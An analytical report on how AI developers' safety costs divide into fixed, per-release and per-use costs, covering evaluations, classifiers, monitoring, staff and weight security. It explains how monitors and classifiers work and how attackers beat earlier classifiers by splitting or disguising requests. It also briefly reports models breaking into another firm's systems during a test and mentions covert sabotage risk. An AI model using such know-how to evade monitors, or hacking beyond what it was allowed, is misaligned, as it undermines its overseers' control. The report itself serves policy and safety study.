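# Fixed and marginal safety costs and their effect on smaller AI developers

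## What developers spend on safety and how the costs arise

AI developers spend money on testing each model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse some requests, monitoring how people use it and protecting it from theft. Some of this spending happens once and produces results the company uses for years, some recurs with each new model, and some grows with each user query. A fixed cost stays the same however much a company produces, and a marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit.

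The mix of one-time and recurring costs affects competition. A one-time expense adds little per model or user at a company with many models and hundreds of millions of users, but it weighs more heavily on a startup with a single model. Critics of AI regulation conclude that safety rules favor the largest developers. According to Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), industry estimates suggest that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, and the true burden on a startup is greater because much of the expense does not shrink with the company. Recurring costs, however, fall mostly on the largest developers, which release the most models and answer the most queries. A small developer may also be able to use tests that a large one has already paid for. The net effect depends on how safety spending divides between one-time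 and recurring costs, and developers have published only partial figures.

### What the work consists of

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Developers use evaluations to judge a model's risks, such as whether it could help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke harmful behavior so that the developer finds the failures before the public does. Safety training changes the model itself. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller, model or detector that flags or blocks harmful inputs and outputs while the main model is in use.

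Monitoring began as something close to classification and has grown because models now work as agents that carry out long tasks on a company's own computers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers figures released in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One system checks an agent's actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions. A separate system reads finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. Software therefore does nearly all the reading, and its cost rises with traffic, while the number of people needed may hardly change.

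Developers also protect a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. They write reports on what they tested and what they found, and these reports take more staff time than their length suggests. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered one section of one report, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also plans to house outside evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

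All of this safety work involves staff costs, and there is no agreed definition of what counts as safety spending. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades companies on risk assessment, safety frameworks (a company's written rules for handling dangerous capabilities), governance, information sharing and other matters. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment because OpenAI has a broader set of evaluations and works with a range of outside testers. The grades are a poor guide to spending because evaluations and outside testing cost money, while publishing a policy costs very little.

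Compute, the use of computing hardware, is the only item with figures. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautions, according to 凤凰网, that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the total effort. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of that went to research and development, which is only a guess to show scale, 6 percent of it would still come to $200 million in three months.

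Even this number depends on a judgment about what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and label it as research, serving customers, monitoring and so on, but they need a supplement to explain how to tell research that makes models more capable from research that does not. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could classify the expense as safety or as product development.

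### Fixed, per-release and per-use costs

A fixed safety cost does not grow with the number of models a developer releases or how much they are used. A car maker that builds a crash-test hall pays for it once, whether it designs two cars or twenty. Likewise, an AI developer pays once to write a set of evaluation questions and the software to run and grade them.

An AI developer has two kinds of marginal safety cost. Per-release costs recur with each new model, because the developer has to rerun its tests and write the report, just as a car maker has to crash-test every new design. Per-use costs recur with each query, as when the developer runs a classifier on it, and are like the cost of the airbag in every car sold.

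OpenAI has disclosed that its new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), so the added cost doubles if the covered work doubles. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring, but the compute still has to come from somewhere. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a laboratory that divides a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two. In the model, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not.

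A developer's total safety cost is *F* + *rN* + *uQ*, where *F* is the fixed cost, *r* the cost per release, *u* the cost per use, *N* the number of models and *Q* the number of queries. The cost per model is *F*/*N* + *r* + *uQ*/*N*. In a made-up example where *F* is $20 million and *r* is $2 million, and excluding the cost of use, a developer with one model pays $22 million, while a developer with ten pays $4 million per model. Economists call this fall in cost per unit as output grows economies of scale. The cost per use does not fall as queries increase unless the developer finds a cheaper way to check them.

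The safety burden is the share of a developer's total spending on a model that goes to safety. Testing that costs $2 million is 20 percent of a $10 million total but 0.4 percent of a $500 million total. If tests cost the same regardless of model size, a per-release cost can therefore burden a small developer just as a fixed cost does.

Most safety activities mix the types of cost:

| Activity | One-time work | Work for each release | Cost of each use |
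|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Writing questions and grading software | Running them, reading the results | None |
| Red-teaming | Building attack tools | Attacking the new model | None |
| Safety training | Building the training code | Collecting new feedback, training | None, unless the model gets worse |
| Classifiers | Gathering examples, training the first version | Adjusting to the new model | Checking inputs and outputs |
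| Monitoring | Building the system | Adapting it to new behavior | Reading the traffic, reviewing alerts |
| Protecting weights | Securing buildings and networks | Little | Little |
| Reports | Drafting the policy and format | Writing up the model | None |

The one-time column understates how often some costs recur. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them and needs to be replaced with a harder one. A cost counted as fixed may therefore recur after only two or three releases.

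### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of making an AI system safe or aligned (acting as its developers and users intend), compared with building it without that work. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI at the time, split this tax into three types.

If a model scores Z on a task before alignment and less than Z afterward, the difference is the performance tax. Leike converts this into money by estimating the extra compute the aligned model needs when answering to get back to Z. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. (Leike gives 40 percent for a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but three additional answers on a tenth of the tasks is 30 percent.) The tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises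 scores.

Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning the model, in researcher time, compute, and pay for the people who give feedback. Time-to-deployment taxes are the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text and little else, into one aligned enough to release. OpenAI had a delay close to this kind in August 2026. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm, during a security test, and an unreleased model called Astra had shown worrying hacking ability. Constantin reported that OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training on the newest models it planned to release for two weeks while it hardened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a shift of resources toward safety at the same time. The delay served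 security as much as alignment, so it stretches Leike's definition, but a late release costs the company the same whatever the reason.

Many researchers use "alignment tax" to mean only the loss in performance. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a formula for the tax in this sense. It assumes that a model encodes safety as a direction *v* of length one in the space of its internal states, and its capabilities as a set of other directions in the same space. The tax rate is τ = ‖*Pv*‖², where *P* projects *v* onto the space that the capability directions span. At τ = 0, the developer can make the model safer without affecting its abilities. At τ = 1, safety lies wholly inside the capability space, and a developer who holds every ability fixed can gain no safety. In between, such a developer can still reach √(1−τ) of the largest possible safety gain, so a rate of 0.19 leaves 90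 percent of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) provides some evidence that the trade-off is real, citing research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. The formula leaves out salaries and lost time, so a developer with a τ of zero could still spend a lot on safety.

Leike classifies safety costs by what the developer loses, while the division into fixed, per-release and per-use costs depends on when the loss recurs. One of Leike's categories can therefore include both one-time and recurring costs. Building the RLHF code is a development tax that a company pays once, while collecting fresh human feedback is a development tax that it pays again for the next model. Leike discusses two futures for alignment research that differ in the same way. In one, each new generation of models needs a set amount of alignment work. If that work would cost 1 percent of the new model's development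 budget, and the AI systems doing it run at a 1,000 percent tax, the total is 11 percent of the budget for every generation. In the other, researchers find a solution that works for models of any capability, and the whole search is a one-time cost. A performance tax is a per-use cost when the developer makes up the loss with extra compute on every answer. The compute for a separate classifier fits none of Leike's categories well, though his general definition, "any additional cost", covers it.

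The timing of safety costs also affects competition. A per-use cost raises the expense of serving each additional customer, whereas a company can recover a fixed cost over years if it has enough customers. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers and a cheaper or less restricted rival is always available. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar view from industry insiders, who said the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

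### Which developers

Large laboratories have many releases and many users. Most are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models among the most capable of their time (some laws define the term more narrowly). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* places five laboratories at the frontier of compute as of late 2025, and OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Large companies can more easily afford safety work, but they don't necessarily do it. Epoch AI ranks SpaceXAI as probably fifth in compute, yet the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade under its older name, xAI.

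A startup that trains its own model faces many of the same safety tasks as a larger developer but has only one or two releases over which to spread the cost. Training a frontier-sized model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). Safety may be a modest share of spending for a startup with a training bill that large, but a heavy burden for one that trains a small model for a few million dollars.

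Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When other people run these models on their own machines, the developer has no traffic to monitor and so no safety cost per use. It also cannot recall a flawed model after release. Some of these developers are large, such as the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and they do not necessarily disclose much about their testing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave Alibaba 26 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek 32, compared with 95 for IBM.

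Far more firms build products on another company's model than train frontier models themselves. The supplier has already done the evaluations and safety training, though the product may add its own risks. Developers had published formal safety documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30 leading AI agents covered in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

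Much of the evidence that compliance severely hurts startups comes from these firms or from other industries altogether. Fortune's figure of nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses in California is the cost of privacy and cybersecurity rules. HKS Student Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* bases its case on PerceptIn, a startup in autonomous driving. Fortune also cites Harvard Kennedy School researchers who found that a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs took a startup from a 13 percent operating margin to a 7 percent loss. If nothing else changed, that 20-point swing means compliance already cost about a tenth of revenue before the rise. The example illustrates well how a fixed cost hurts a small firm, but it doesn't measure the cost of testing a language model.

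Legislators often use a size threshold to separate large developers from small ones, so that a law applies only above a certain level of training compute, revenue or spending. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### Claims to test

The argument that safety costs favor large developers has three steps, and each can fail without the others.

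1. Safety costs are mostly fixed. This holds if developers can reuse their evaluations, classifiers and staff from model to model, and it weakens with every cost like OpenAI's 20 percent, which grows with the work it covers.
2. They therefore weigh more on small developers. Leike judged that most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, did not depend on the model's size, which supports the claim. He added that a company tends to put a bigger team on a bigger model, which cuts against it. The "therefore" also assumes that a small developer has to do the same work as a large one.
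3. They shrink with each release. Code and data carry over, so the second model should cost less to make safe than the first. The doubt, which Leike raised himself, is that at some point more capable models will need techniques that nobody has built yet.

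## How much of the work on evaluations, classifiers and staff can be reused

Developers can reuse most of the tools they build for safety work but few of the findings. For example, a developer can give the same test questions to any model, but each model's answers describe only that model. The share of the work that goes into building tools, rather than applying them, differs a lot between evaluations, classifiers, staff and security.

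### Evaluations

For each new model, a developer can reuse its evaluation questions, its grading software and the practice computer networks that models attack in tests of hacking ability. Other companies can use some of this too. For example, Anthropic (2026) has released some of its automated tests.

Each new model needs new evaluation runs and new elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, and both take compute. A model can fail a hard task because the tester phrased the request badly or gave it the wrong tools, and a developer that accepts that result will underestimate the risk. Engineers therefore try many prompts, connect the model to search engines or code editors, and sometimes train it further on the kind of task being tested. They often also need a version of the model without refusal training, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do. Developers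 can reuse the general methods but have to redo most of the tuning, since a prompt that got the best out of one model may work badly on its successor.

Specialists then have to read the answers. Software can mark a multiple-choice test, but a biologist has to judge whether a long set of laboratory instructions would work. Models can do some of this grading, though people still have to check the results.

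The last step is the write-up. Anthropic publishes a system card, which details a model's abilities and risks, with each new model family. The card for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, is 319 pages long, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's plan to sell shares. The page count overstates the safety cost, because a system card also covers benchmark results and training details that customers want. A developer can reuse much of the format and the description of methods from the previous card, but not the results.

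The best public evidence on how much work these reruns take is indirect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its self-imposed set of rules on catastrophic risks. The first version, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold jump in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The company later lengthened the interval to six months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, quotes the company's explanation that the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. Those teams already had question sets and software, which suggests that rerunning the tests still took substantial work. Anthropic had its own reasons to prefer a looser rule, and the commentary considers the new wording weaker,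 but the explanation is consistent with the work that elicitation and expert grading involve.

### Which new models need a full assessment

A developer that released ten models in a year would pay these costs ten times if every release needed the full safety work. The large developers have written rules that do not require it for every release.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model qualified if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to estimate the combined effect of the improvements.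 The officer in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing.

Under this rule, the number of full assessments depends little on the number of releases. If a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms every year, its effective compute grows ninefold. Fourfold growth then takes about seven and a half months, so the company reaches the six-month limit first. It does about two full assessments a year whether it releases two models or ten. The remaining releases need only the automated check, which is also the most reusable part of the process.

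A company with one release a year gains nothing from the exemption. More than six months of improvements will normally have accumulated since its last assessment, so every release needs a full one, and the existing model may need another between releases if the company keeps improving it. Anthropic wrote the rule for itself, but a regulator that copied it would require less assessment work per release from companies that release often.

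The cost also depended on what the tests found. If Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below its danger levels, the work ended there. Otherwise, it had to strengthen its protections, assess whether the model needed even stronger ones, and check that the new safeguards withstood persistent attempts at misuse. A developer with a weak model pays for one assessment where a frontier developer may pay for three, which favors small developers.

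Anthropic could also rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This shortcut stops working once models can do the tasks. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of the thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised a separate sabotage risk report, on whether the model might covertly undermine the company's work, for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The reusable tests therefore settled less of the question, and staff had to write a new argument for each model to cover the rest.

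The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, separates automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives". OpenAI can run the automated tests often enough to keep up with frequent releases, and a high score is a reason to start a deep dive. In a deep dive, experts probe the model by hand, and the company may commission outside work such as laboratory biology experiments. The automated tests are mostly a fixed cost plus some compute, while deep dives are almost entirely a per-release cost that OpenAI pays only for models that look dangerous.

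Expensive safety work can arrive quickly, even before a model is released, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. Strong results from internal tests came in on August 7, 2026, and OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for hacking, Constantin reported. The company paused some of its training, then ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

### From releases to the calendar

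In February 2026 Anthropic changed what its safety reports cover. The July revision of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires Risk Reports on the company's models as they stand at publication. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in force, and whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its August 2025 overview of its safety practices (Anthropic, 2025) listed system cards but no such reports. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, a developer might cover a broad category of models in a single analysis and so avoid writing a new one for each release.

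Suppose a report costs *R* and a developer releases *n* models a year. If the developer must produce a report for each release, it pays *nR* a year, or *R* per model. If it must produce one every *T* months instead, it pays 12*R*/*T* a year, or 12*R*/(*Tn*) per model. The periodic report is a fixed cost, although it recurs, because additional models and users do not add to it.

The calendar rule is cheaper for any developer that releases more models a year than the number of reports due, which is four if reports are quarterly and two if they are half-yearly. If each quarterly report cost a hypothetical $1 million, a developer with eight releases a year would pay $500,000 per model, and a developer with one release would pay $4 million. A per-release rule would cost both of them $1 million per model.

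The next table applies the different rules to two developers whose effective compute grows ninefold a year. It counts how often each developer has to do the work but leaves out the cost, because a comprehensive assessment and a Risk Report are different kinds of work.

| Rule | Times a year, with 1 release | Times a year, with 8 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment at every release | 1 | 8 |
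| Anthropic's first policy (2023): every fourfold jump, and every three months | 4 or more | 4 or more |
| Version 2.2 (2025): fourfold jump or six months of improvements | 1 or 2 | About 2 |
| Risk Reports (2026): every three to six months | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |

The saving is smaller than the formula implies. A report on eight models takes longer to write than a report on one, and Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model family. Review also adds hours. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of outside trustees) must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. An independent reviewer reads the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly.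 This review recurs with each report, so it is also a fixed cost.

The footnote on broad analyses also recommends choosing which developers must provide them in a way that avoids unnecessary compliance burden on smaller companies. Small companies would need that exemption more under a calendar rule than under a per-release rule, for the reason shown in the $4 million example.

### Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check the text going into and out of a model. The company generates synthetic examples from a "constitution" of plain-language rules and trains the classifiers on them. None of this depends on the model that the classifiers will guard. A request for nerve-agent instructions looks the same whichever model receives it, and a dangerous answer looks much the same whichever model writes it. For a new model, the developer has to check that the classifier works on its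 style of writing and perhaps adjust the score at which it blocks an answer.

Probes are harder to move. A probe is a small formula applied to a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. In its simplest form the formula is

*s* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations at some point in the model, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. The developer runs labeled examples of harmful and harmless text through the model, collects *h* for each, and finds the *w* and *b* that best separate them. But the numbers in *h* have no shared meaning across models. A combination of activations that tracks talk of toxins in one model usually tracks something else in another, and *h* may not even have the same length. The old *w* is useless on the new model, so the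 developer has to fit a new one.

Refitting the probe takes little compute, because *w* may hold only a few thousand numbers and the labeled examples can be reused. Testing the new probe against people trying to get past it takes more work. Anthropic considers the effort worthwhile, and its newest classifier system adds probes to the text checks. As of July 2026, nobody had found a universal jailbreak against that system, which would be a single method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests.

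A text classifier transfers between models more easily than a probe, but it costs more per query. The classifier has to run separately on every query, while a probe uses numbers that the main model has already computed and costs almost nothing to run.

Whether a probe or a text classifier is cheaper overall depends on the number of queries. Suppose, for illustration, that refitting and testing a probe costs $200,000 per model and that the probe saves two hundredths of a cent per query compared with a text classifier. The probe would pay for itself after a billion queries. A laboratory with hundreds of millions of users would reach that volume quickly. A startup might retire the model first, in which case a text classifier that it can reuse with its next model would be cheaper. Developers can also lower the cost per query by screening all traffic with a probe and running the expensive classifier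 only on what the probe flags.

Classifiers also need work between releases, because attackers keep looking for ways around them. Anthropic pays outsiders to find holes in its classifiers and has promised in its current policy to keep its protections at least as robust over time. One repair can protect every model that uses the same classifier, so this upkeep is mostly a fixed cost. Some findings have several uses. Experts from Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, told Anthropic which signals are common when an adult grooms a child, and the company used their advice to update its classifiers, usage policy and tests for future models.

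Classifier costs rise with the number of harms and products a company covers. A classifier that detects grooming does not help against bioweapons, so each new harm needs its own examples and experts. Anthropic runs classifiers for several areas of child safety, for violations of its usage policy and for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack the model. It is also extending its scans for child abuse material to new products. A company with a single narrow product can skip much of this work.

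Safety filters burden users and developers beyond the compute they use. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, when a request to Claude Fable 5 sets off the biology or cybersecurity filters, Anthropic sends it to an older, weaker model and notifies the user. A legitimate biologist then gets a worse answer, and Anthropic has to keep the older model running. How much overhead adds to total compute depends on how much of the work it applies to. If the riskiest work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the 20 percent overhead for monitoring it would add 2 percent to the total.

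### Staff

In any one year, a safety team of fifty costs the same whether the company releases three models or four, so salaries look fixed. Over several years, the company hires more staff when the work outgrows the team, so salaries rise in steps, which accountants call a step cost.

In the short run, an additional release may add nothing to safety spending and still use up the team's time. Anthropic described this when it gave up its three-month testing schedule. Its teams did not necessarily grow to meet the schedule, but they had less time for deeper tests and better methods. A company can hold its safety payroll steady while releasing more models, but its testing then becomes less thorough.

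Anthropic's documents suggest that safety work grows largely because the list of risks does. In August 2025 the company's thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that can do AI research. By July 2026 they also covered misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The company had also written a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's SB 53 and other regulations, which added hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Specialists in these subjects cannot easily replace one another. A virologist, for example, would be of little help in testing for network intrusion. Anthropic also offers Claude in more than 170 countries and increasingly uses native speakers to write test prompts and judge the answers, so covering another language better means finding more people.

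This report earlier counted drafting a safety policy as one-time work, but companies also revise their policies. Anthropic's has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the revisions were presumably small edits. Revisions are a recurring expense, but still a fixed one, because they cost the same whether a company has one model or twenty.

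Some safety work can be reused. Anthropic reports considerable overlap in the requirements of voluntary safety frameworks, so the same evidence can satisfy several of them. Its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse across accounts, serves all of the company's models. Testers also get faster because experience with earlier models teaches them where to start, though a developer can lose that knowledge, unlike a question set, when a tester leaves. More traffic requires few additional reviewers because software does nearly all the reading.

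Embedded evaluators, outsiders whom a company houses, are a newer ongoing cost. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has begun working with the ones it planned to house. He wants legislation to include embedded evaluators as one of five principles. They stay whether or not a release is coming, and company staff have to arrange their access and answer their questions. Supporting them might take a few people at a company with thousands of employees. A startup of thirty would need nearly as many if the evaluators asked the same questions.

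### What laboratories disclose about safety spending

Public data on the number of safety staff is poor. Anthropic's July 2026 overview names several of its safety teams, including Safeguards, the Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science, but does not give their sizes.

Compute is better documented because of one disclosure. Anthropic's safety work took 6 percent of research compute in a week of July 2026, half the share that went to research run by AI itself (about 12 percent), EconoTimes reported. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to coordinate the pace of development. Determining whether safety compute is a fixed cost would require the share over several years, not a single week. A fixed cost would take a smaller share as the research budget grew, while a cost that scales with research would keep the same share.

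Spending data allow a rough version of that test. You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023. The earlier guess of $200 million a quarter for safety compute is nearly twice that over a year. One July week may not be typical, but safety compute has almost certainly grown many times over since 2023, which rules out a permanently fixed cost. The growth does not prove that each model requires more safety work, though, because the 6 percent may include open-ended research that Anthropic chose to expand as it grew richer.

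The headline figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) do not list safety spending separately, so they don't show how much of it can be reused. Anthropic filed the statement on October 26 to sell shares to the public and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the quarter, an operating loss of $567 million, and about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for its donation-matching program.

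Company accounts are a poor source of figures on safety spending because they usually sort expenses by function. The salaries of safety researchers would fall under research and development, while the compute for classifiers on customer traffic would count as a cost of serving customers. Someone would have to decide which expenses in each category count as safety and separate them out.

Companies also have reasons to describe the same spending differently to different audiences. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic is downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Investors presumably want those costs to be small. A few weeks later, in an essay arguing for stricter rules, Amodei wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Both accounts may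 be accurate, but neither helps much in estimating the cost.

### Security

Of these expenses, protecting a model's weights is the closest to a pure fixed cost, because most of the work goes into securing the company that holds them. Anthropic uses two-party controls, so that no single person can access a model alone, and checks each user's access. It also reviews its suppliers' security and protects its buildings. Once these controls are in place, a tenth model can go into the same storage at little additional cost.

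The cost of security depends mainly on a company's most capable model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set stricter security standards for more capable models. The lowest had to stop most opportunistic attackers, the next had to protect against skilled attackers without government backing, and the one above that had to protect against states. A company can protect all its models at the highest level any of them requires, so another model at that level or below adds almost nothing to the cost. A startup with a single model near the frontier needs roughly the same protection as a laboratory with ten such models, but a startup with a weak model needs only the lowest level.

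Security costs can jump without any new release or customer. Anthropic's 2026 policy ties several expensive plans to a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. They include "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and a plan to collect logs of all critical development work and search them with AI for threats, including threats from the company's own staff. In the amended filing of November 2, Anthropic warned that it might meet the threshold imminently, and on November 10 it said that it had. The log searches will grow with the amount of work the company does, so their cost is more like that of monitoring than a fixed security cost.

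Security has other recurring costs. Anthropic sells access to its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and every additional data center that holds a copy of the weights must also be defended. More employees mean more accounts to check. These costs rise with the size of the business but hardly at all with the number of models.

Some security spending is also not strictly a safety cost. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on its models would protect them from theft even if they were harmless, because a rival with a stolen copy could sell the same product. Only protection beyond what the company would buy for commercial reasons counts as a safety cost. For a startup whose model few people would bother to steal, nearly all the security required by a safety rule would count.

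## Whether safety costs fall from one model to the next

A developer that reuses its tests, classifiers and trained staff should spend less on making its second model safe than it spent on the first. But the second model is usually more capable, so it may pass the old tests, need stronger protection and do damage that the first could not. Developers have measured some of the savings carefully, but they have mostly described the new expenses without estimating their cost.

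### InstructGPT and the reuse of data and code

The earliest public estimate is for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike made a "pretty rough" guess that developing InstructGPT cost about 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3.

Leike also thought that a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of work to align. If a model ten times larger also cost ten times as much to develop, the same alignment work would come to between 0.5 and 2 percent of the larger model's cost. The work would cost the same, and its share would fall only because the rest of the budget had grown.

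The work did get faster, though. Leike's team collected prompts and example answers, fine-tuned the model on them, collected people's comparisons of its answers, trained a reward model to predict those preferences, ran reinforcement learning against the reward model, and had people evaluate the result. These steps ran in sequence, and each usually needed some debugging. The process took about nine months for GPT-3. By 2022 the team could get a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

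Leike warned against assuming that saving would continue, because human feedback works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need AI systems to help judge it, and in 2022 engineers were still building those tools. A laboratory that had cut its old process to three months would then have to develop a new one.

### Problems solved once and problems that grow

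The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between "once-and-done" and "ongoing" technical problems can describe both possibilities. Fire-resistant construction is an example of the first kind, because engineers can use the same materials in much larger buildings than they first had in mind, at little extra cost. Computer security is ongoing because each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new ways in, and defenders have to keep up.

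Cotton-Barratt uses a curve to distinguish once-and-done safety problems from ongoing ones. *C* is the total investment in a technology's capabilities, *S*(*C*) is the investment in safety needed to keep it safe at that level, and the safety tax is the ratio *S*(*C*)/*C*. For a once-and-done problem, *S* stops growing after someone finds the solution, so the tax shrinks toward zero as *C* grows. For an ongoing problem, *S* keeps growing, and the tax falls, holds steady or rises depending on whether *S* grows more slowly than *C*, at the same rate or faster.

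Many problems take a large effort at the start and a smaller one from then on. The simplest formula for this is *S* = *F* + *kC*, which makes the tax *S*/*C* equal to *F*/*C* + *k*. If *F* is 10 and *k* is 0.02, the tax is 12 percent when *C* is 100, 3 percent when *C* is 1,000 and 2.1 percent when *C* is 10,000, and it stays above 2 percent however large *C* gets.

Real curves may not be this smooth. Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax for AI to rise to a peak and then settle, with the peak probably coming when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. If that is right, falling costs today are weak evidence about costs in the next few generations. The curve also depends on how much risk people will accept. A developer that will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster has a higher curve than one that will accept one in a thousand, and the two curves may be far apart when nobody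 knows how hard the problem is.

AI safety work contains problems of both kinds. Some of its costs have fallen very quickly.

### Cheaper classifiers

The best-documented fall is in the compute needed to run Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the original system added 23.7 percent to the guarded model's compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared three newer designs with the previous generation and paid people to attack each one.

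| System | How it works | Compute (previous generation = 100) | Attack attempts per serious flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Checks the question and the answer separately | 100 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | Reads the answer together with the question | 150 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier reads everything and passes about 10 percent to a larger one | 27.8 | 114,000 |
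| Production system | Probe reads everything and passes about 5.5 percent to a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 |

A serious flaw was an attack that drew out harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions.

The compute Anthropic needed for its safety classifiers rose before it fell. Attackers had beaten the previous generation by splitting or disguising a request so that neither the question nor the answer looked dangerous alone. Reading the two together made these attacks harder, but it required a larger classifier that raised compute by half. If Anthropic had stopped there, its next model would have been more expensive to protect than the last.

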